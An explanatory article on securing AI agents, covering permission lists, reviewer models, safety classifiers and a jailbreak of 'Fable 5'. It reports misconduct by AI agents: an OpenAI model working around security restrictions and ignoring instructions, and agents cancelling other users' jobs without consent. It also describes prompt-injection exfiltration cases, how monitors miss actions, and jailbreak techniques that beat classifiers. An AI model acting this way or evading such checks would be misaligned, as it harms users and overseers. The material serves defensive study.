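Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quicker test that a product team can apply before it writes any code. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

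- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. An agent may also switch to a different two partway through a task. For example, it could research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

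The rule is easy to remember and identifies the most dangerous combination. Meta acknowledges that it does not cover mistakes or excessive permissions. A coding agent that reads only trusted files satisfies the rule but could still delete a production database by accident.

### An email assistant

Suppose an employee at the travel firm tells the assistant to send a colleague, Priya, the details she asked for about the Leeds meeting. The assistant searches the inbox for "Leeds" and finds Priya's message, along with one from a stranger that contains a hidden instruction to send the employee's passport scan to an outside address.

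The firm has given the assistant these permissions:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read and search mail | This employee's mailbox only |
| Send a message without attachments to a colleague | Allowed |
| Send anything outside the firm, or attach a file | Only after the employee approves |
| Send an identity document | Only to the firm's visa agent, after the employee approves |
| Delete mail or set up automatic forwarding | Never |

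The mail tool enforces the list. The firm could also use any of the other defences, and each would stop a different part of the attack:

| Defence | Effect on the hostile message | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | The model usually ignores the order but sometimes obeys it | Little, if the developer trained it well |
| A plan fixed in advance | The message cannot add a second email but can alter the reply to Priya | Carrying out whatever an email turns out to require |
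| CaMeL with policies | The message cannot add an email or put data into the reply that Priya may not read | Writing to an address that appears only in an email |
| Rule of Two: known senders only | The assistant never reads the message | Answering new customers |
| Rule of Two: approval for outside mail | The assistant cannot send the scan unless the employee approves | Answering customers while the employee is away |
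| The permission list | The mail tool rejects the scan, even if the employee approves | Sending the scan to a hotel that needs it |

The permission list gives the most protection for the least lost work. The rule on identity documents keeps the assistant from doing one rare task, which the employee can do by hand. Limiting the assistant to known senders protects less than it seems to, because hostile emails that appeared to come from trusted senders often succeeded in tests by Wei and colleagues.

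A hostile message can still get past most of these defences by changing what the assistant writes to Priya. The reply might give her the wrong time or ask her to approve a payment. The software would not block it, because the plan included a reply to Priya, she is a colleague, and the reply has no attachment. For this reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating mail within an organisation as safe. The employee could catch the change by reading every reply before it goes out, but this would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

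### Permissions that are too broad

The simplest way to connect an agent to a mailbox is to give it the employee's login, which lets it do everything the employee can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The FORTIS results suggest that models will often use a broad tool for a narrow job if one is available. The firm should therefore provide a tool that reads one mailbox, rather than a general tool and an instruction to be careful.

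Cutting an agent's permissions too far can make it much less useful. AgentDojo includes a defence that selects the tools for each task in advance and disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested it on the benchmark's banking tasks. The defence stopped every attack, but the agent's utility score fell from 87% to 25%. Only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded without the defence, so a firm using it would have given up most of the agent's work to remove a fairly small risk.

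A sensible permission can also fail because of a bug in the code that enforces it. The system proposed in *The Same Zero* checked where messages were going by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool names its address fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. A safer check would reject any call with a field it does not recognise.

Testers can find such gaps without waiting for a model to misbehave. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the forbidden tool calls directly into the agent's run, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. The travel firm could test each line of its permission list this way. If the mail tool sends a test passport scan to an outside address, the rule does not work, however well the model behaves.

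### Approval fatigue

Human approval fills the gaps in a permission list, but it depends on people paying attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists users who confirm warnings blindly among the ways its rule can fail. If an employee approves 40 actions a day and a hostile one arrives every three months, the employee will have approved about 2,400 harmless requests in a row before seeing it.

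Even attentive people can miss stolen data in an email, because an attacker can hide it using characters that do not appear on screen. Reviewing a message is also much harder through a voice assistant than at a desk.

Employees will probably review approval requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. The firm can let the assistant draft messages and search mail freely, and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and emails to people outside the firm. Each request should show the exact recipient, amount and attachments, because a summary written by the model may leave out what an attacker changed. The firm can also send an occasional harmless test request that employees ought to reject. If most of them approve it, the firm should not count approval as a safeguard. Some firms have another model review actions before or instead of a person, which has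 its own problems.

### Authority passed to sub-agents

In large tasks, a main agent often gives parts of the work to other agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent hands over to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent nor the main agent changed its plan.

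The main agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated everything in the request as instructions from its user, including the hidden instruction, so its planning model planned an extra email to the outside address. All three agents had followed their own rules, but the notification agent trusted text that the first two had treated as untrusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the data keeps its tags. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The fix made agents complete fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. It lowered the attack success rate only slightly compared with CaMeL on each agent, but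 an attacker who knows how a firm's agents are connected could deliberately exploit the flaw it closes.

Least privilege would have stopped this attack without the new protocol, because the task needed only Slack and the notification agent also had an email tool. When one agent calls another, it should pass on only the permissions the subtask requires, and the software should never let a sub-agent do anything the original user could not have authorised.

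## Reviewing what an agent is trying to do

The travel firm's booking service rejects any payment above £200. If an employee needs a hotel for three nights at £180 a night, the assistant could book each night separately, and the service would accept all three payments. The employee's manager might welcome this, or might have set the limit so that somebody would look at a £540 bill. Checking the payments against the permission list won't show which, because each one is permitted. Somebody has to consider what the payments are for, and if the assistant works quickly and unattended, the reviewer may have to be another AI system.

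### Goals in plain language

A reviewer needs to know the agent's goal, which is easier to learn when the agent is built on a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that such agents are safer than earlier kinds because people can read their goals. The agents they describe keep their goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. Software feeds these to a language model, which writes the next plan.

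They compare this with training an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise a score. In a boat-racing game, one such agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. Another learned to open chests where keys were scarce, and kept collecting keys after it had plenty. A designer can tell a language agent to win the race, and the model knows enough about racing not to go in circles. If it still writes a bad plan, a person or another AI can read the plan and stop it.

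To illustrate how much this might matter, they start from an estimate by Carlsmith that multiplies four probabilities, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, to get a chance of about 10% that people catastrophically lose control of a future general AI. Lowering the first three probabilities in line with their argument gives 0.05% under one set of guesses and 1.9% under another that makes smaller cuts. These differ by a factor of almost 40, so the result depends mostly on the guesses.

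The argument also fits the agents of 2023 better than later ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that nobody would tell the model its output was driving an agent, so it would have no reason to write misleading plans. But scaffolds now routinely list the model's tools in its prompt. Developers also train models for agent work with reinforcement learning, and plain-language goals were supposed to avoid the failures of that method. The written goal is therefore one of several influences on the agent, and the habits that training rewarded may be stronger.

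A readable goal can also be a bad one, as ChaosGPT's was. Yum objected that making AI easier to align makes it easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim concerned only the loss of human control.

### A second opinion on the plan

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that an older model such as GPT-4 could grade a more advanced model's plans for effectiveness and danger, and that software could stop the agent whenever a plan failed. Seth Herd, who writes about aligning language model agents, worked out a fuller version in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*. It could run like this:

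1. The agent writes a plan.
2. The software gives the plan and the goals to a fresh instance of a language model, which has not read the agent's earlier work. It asks how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect could be.
3. Other fresh instances estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and the software averages their estimates.
4. If the risk is too high, the agent revises the plan or asks a person.

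A reviewer of the hotel plan would see three bookings where one would be enough, and could ask whether the manager had agreed to that. Herd expects safety reviews to take little extra effort, because developers will already want to check whether plans work and can check their safety in the same way.

His later essay *System 2 alignment* (psychologists use "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking) proposes matching the amount of review to the importance of the decision. Looking up a timetable might need no review, while cancelling a group booking might need several. He would also review changes to the agent's memory and subgoals. An agent can go wrong before it acts, for example by adopting the subgoal of keeping a plan from its user.

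Herd himself points out that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent, and may approve a plan because it is described as very safe. He adds that review takes time and computing power, and that developers will be tempted to weaken it if it is slow or rejects too much. More fundamentally, he doubts whether agents will reliably try to pursue the goals people give them, and says he does not know whether these methods would work on a highly capable AI.

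There is good evidence for using a fresh instance as the reviewer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge code and tool use that appeared either as the model's own earlier answer in the conversation or in a user's message in a new conversation. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own.

In a coding test, models that rated their own code in a new conversation scored a working solution above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated it in reply to a follow-up question, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single answer. In another test, this bias toward its own work made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an injected instruction. More reasoning did not reliably help. Explicitly telling a model that it had written something made little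 difference.

The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had actually just taken. A firm that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples may therefore overrate it if the agent in the product will review its own work in the same conversation.

Reviewing in a new conversation removes this bias, but a second copy of the model still has the same weights. If training has taught the model to treat vague requests as permission, the copy will probably do the same. Using another model may help, but Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also favoured the output of related models, so a model from a different developer is probably the safer choice.

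### Automatic review in coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a review of this kind in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Auto mode is for users who are tired of approving every command. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review. A separate model, Sonnet 4.6 in the version described, checks every other action before it runs. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only if it would block it.

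The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because injected instructions usually arrive there. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Without them, though, the reviewer cannot check where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

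| Test | Quick answer alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic because it comes from actions in real sessions. It is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

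In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The agent presumably made the same mistake when it attempted the action, as you would expect if the two share a flaw.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person. Some limit is necessary because the chance of a miss grows with repeated attempts. At a 17% miss rate, three independent attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one action past the reviewer that it should have blocked.

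A careful person might well do better than this, but few people stay careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session with one clearly dangerous command hidden among the approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in the session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own systems.

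Auto mode also looks better than manual approval in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The same article reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual actions, which is useful for deciding where to put human approval. Users may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading them. The travel firm's employee is more likely to notice a plan to split a hotel bill than anything odd about the second of three £180 payments.

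OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer, which checks only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in three.

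The Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases where the agent went too far, and wrongly rejected about 1% of real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands. A model hiding its intentions could also make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

These reviewers may do much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode does not review, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so it probably overstates the miss rate in ordinary work.

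How much a reviewer adds also depends on the agent's model. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without review and 5.8% with Codex's reviewer. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it, so the reviewer could add little to the protection from the models' own training. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

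### When acceptable steps add up badly

A reviewer that considers one action at a time can still approve all three hotel bookings. OpenAI had this kind of problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, to finish a task, the model sometimes worked around security restrictions or ignored instructions about where to share its work.

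Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, but this model kept trying. An agent that keeps trying has more chances to find a combination of steps that no rule forbids, and each refusal can teach it something about what the rules check. The result can be one nobody would have approved, even though each step looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group:

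- It built new tests from the incidents. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
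- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions.

The memory problem is a practical objection to relying on plain-language goals, because the model may stop following a goal at the top of the prompt after several hours. Training can help, and so can a scaffold that repeats the goal at intervals, as Herd suggests.

To test the changes, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a destructive command that timed out before it could run, so its low rating may have been partly due to luck.

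OpenAI gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate. It noted that the model might not repeat a misaligned action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Since the test used known failures, it is little evidence of whether the monitor would recognise a new kind of failure. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but it may have missed some.

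Trajectory review also works best alongside review before each action. By the time a pattern is clear, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file, and pausing the session will not undo that.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Reviewing a whole trajectory gets harder when several agents share the work. In Claude Code, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a reviewer that saw only the sub-agent's work would treat the task as authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions again before its results return to the main agent.

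A team of agents can produce a worse result than one agent working alone, even if every handover is legitimate. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

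Nobody could meet both targets. In the test set, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which put the average cost at $1,445 or more. The agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one target for the other.

Some runs used a single agent, and others used a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same model. With a team, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview dropped by only 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17. A firm therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from how one agent behaves or from the same team's results on another task.

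Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. They had a language model read the logs of each run. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data and to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4.

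This is fairly strong evidence for the sepsis task, although the model that labelled the logs had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The researchers also tried changing how the team was organised. These were the average gains on the sepsis task, compared with the basic team:

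| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, possibly due to chance |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 points |
| One coding agent named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | 31.8 points |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 points |

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. The safety lead worked better, probably because one agent had to check the finished software and had the authority to change any part of it. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents' decisions more cautious rather than by leading them to test more.

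The lead agent could edit every file in the project, which conflicts with the principle of least privilege. The coding agents that ignored problems outside their own tasks showed the kind of restraint that a permission list is meant to enforce. A firm can accept one agent with broad access if it reviews that agent more closely than the others.

All of these results come from Claude models on tasks with deliberately conflicting goals. The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, but for most of the newer models, the gap between the team's score and the single agent's was smaller to begin with.

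### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. Agents that belong to different people may have conflicting goals, as when several employees' assistants compete for the last rooms in a hotel. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios where the users shared something scarce. The separate agents could message each other.

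| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In a fourth setting, where assistants placed group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often. Some of those requests mattered for safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

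With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, so a high group score does not prove that the agents treated each user properly.

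The clinic's calendar was full, so agents often put an urgent patient on a waiting list or booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Stricter booking instructions and a rule to act on information from other callers raised the success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both results were better than the single agent's.

The main problem with group orders seems to have been timing. Other agents had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in its context at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the block. With Sonnet 5, 62% succeeded, compared with 30%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost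 no difference here, although having a lead had helped at every group size with the computing budget.

These scores don't reflect one drawback of using a single agent. It has to see everyone's requests and act for all of them, so one successful prompt injection could expose the whole group. The travel firm could instead keep its employees' assistants separate and have the booking service refuse a group reservation until the assistant making it has read every message from the others.

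## Combining layers of protection and judging whether they suffice

Every safeguard described so far lets something through, so developers combine several and rely on one to catch what another misses, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. This works well when the safeguards fail on different attacks, because a layer that misses the same attacks as the others may add very little.

### How developers build a safety classifier

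A safety classifier is often a language model too, but its only job is to score text for harm. To train one, a developer needs many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and real conversations about building chemical weapons are fortunately scarce. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic generates the examples from written rules:

1. Staff write a constitution, in this case a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry.
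2. A helpful-only model, which has had no harmlessness training, writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known types of jailbreak. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developer fine-tunes the classifiers on all of this, together with ordinary requests from contractors, so that they learn to leave harmless users alone.

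The permitted categories help keep the classifiers from blocking everything related to a dangerous subject. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate fresh data without waiting for real cases.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the model has finished. The developer chooses the threshold, and lowering it stops more attacks but also interrupts more harmless answers.

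### Results for the first version

The main results of the 2025 paper come from two systems. The first was a prototype that 405 people were invited to attack, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

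The second system, meant for practical use, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. However, the 95% comes from an automated test, not from human attackers who could study the system and adapt. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single system both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and rarely refused harmless requests.

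One tester's apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which could still send the user up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier on its own would have missed this.

### A cheaper and stronger version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past the older design. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the prompt.

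These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a difficult science test without them, but only 32% and 49% under two such attacks. This loss of capability, called a jailbreak tax, gives some protection. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, so an attacker could probably find a third that lowers it even less.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the prompt. By itself, the new classifier used 50% more computing power than the older pair. To reduce this, they first ran a check that needs little computing power, and the exchange classifier examined only the suspicious conversations.

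The first check in the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the guarded model already computes. For one open model, the team estimated that a probe would need about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. The software averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the exchange classifier, and the software then combined the two scores with roughly equal weight. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its alarms lead only to a second check.

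Testers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
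| Exchange classifier alone | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing power is very large, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time. The target questions and the payments also changed partway through the series.

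The size of the improvement in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design, as rebuilt for their study, had a rate of only 0.073%. On a service with 10 million requests a day, even 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day, most of them probably of harmless requests.

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the newest system answer all eight questions. The paid testers also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. So even when a bounty programme finds no such jailbreak, better-equipped attackers may still find one.

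### When layers fail on the same attacks

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, getting past one makes an attack no more likely to get past the others. The share that gets past all three is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 2% of attacks exploit a weakness all three layers share, so these attacks always succeed. Each layer still misses 10% overall, which means it misses about 8.2% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets through is

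0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%

This is 20 times the figure for independent layers, although a test of any single layer would give the same result in both cases. The difference shows up only when testers follow the same attacks through the whole system:

| Attacks remaining, out of 1,000 | Independent layers | Layers with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 100 | 100 |
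| After two layers | 10 | about 27 |
| After three layers | 1 | about 21 |

With the shared weakness, the third layer misses 10% of all attacks but 77% of those that reach it. Halving its overall miss rate to 5% without removing the weakness would barely change the share of attacks that get past every layer. Adding a fourth layer that caught only half of all attacks but failed independently of the others would cut that share to about 1%. Adding a mediocre safeguard of a different kind can therefore stop more attacks than improving an existing one.

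Layers can share a weakness for several reasons. If the guarded model and its classifier come from the same base model, the same disguise may get past both. If a developer trains several classifiers on examples from one constitution, a danger missing from that constitution will be missing from all of their training. Layers can also depend on the same software. The bug that let 128 extra tokens through would have weakened any classifier whose alarms went through that code.

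Layers are more likely to fail separately if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ran a probe and several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe and a small classifier agreed less than two classifiers did about which exchanges were most suspicious, even though all had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the classifiers use the text. Ball and colleagues also concluded that a filter needs, among other things, access to the guarded model's internals.

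The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they used to report its success, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. They also measured how closely the scores agreed rather than how many attacks beat both. A probe may not help much if the model it guards doesn't represent a request as harmful.

Safeguards that don't interpret language differ more in how they fail. A mail tool that rejects every identity document can fail because of a bug or a missing rule, but persuasive wording has no effect on it. A monitor that reviews a whole trajectory can catch a pattern that no single message reveals, though possibly only after some damage has been done.

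### The release and suspension of Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 publicly tested a layered design. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too capable at hacking for general release, so a lot depended on the safeguards added to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

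Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers during each conversation, and analysed usage afterwards for signs of misuse. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5.

In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic explained how the classifiers should treat different requests:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
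|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power systems | Block |
| High-risk, but with legitimate uses | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk, with some use to attackers | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow |

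The blocked requests in the last two rows form what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic designed the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything very dangerous. This margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

When a classifier blocked a request, the system sent it to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. This fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user may still get a useful answer.

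Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

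Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his side had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

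### Was the suspension justified?

On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all companies would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted it exercised through a transparent process set out in law.

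Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. If these tests are right, this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* took the government's concern more seriously. Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If users could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the same danger. A government could well step in over a comparable risk from another technology.

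Much therefore depends on whether Amazon's method, or an extension of it, could have unlocked the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic reported that the method exposed none of them. FAR.AI's outside test, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also found that Fable 5's safeguards held, though only against the techniques FAR.AI tried. Still, the most detailed account of Amazon's finding comes from Anthropic, which has the most to lose from it.

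In its defence, Anthropic also conflates whether a safeguard failed with whether the failure did any harm. The company described the behaviour as routine defensive work inside the safety margin, yet its categories list exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block. The demonstration code therefore looks like a real failure, even if its consequences were trivial. The first statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and Anthropic's 30 June account included the exploit code.

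The 99% figure for the repaired classifier is also narrower than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique, so the figure is little evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who changes the technique. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that defences with excellent results on known attacks can do very badly against adaptive ones.

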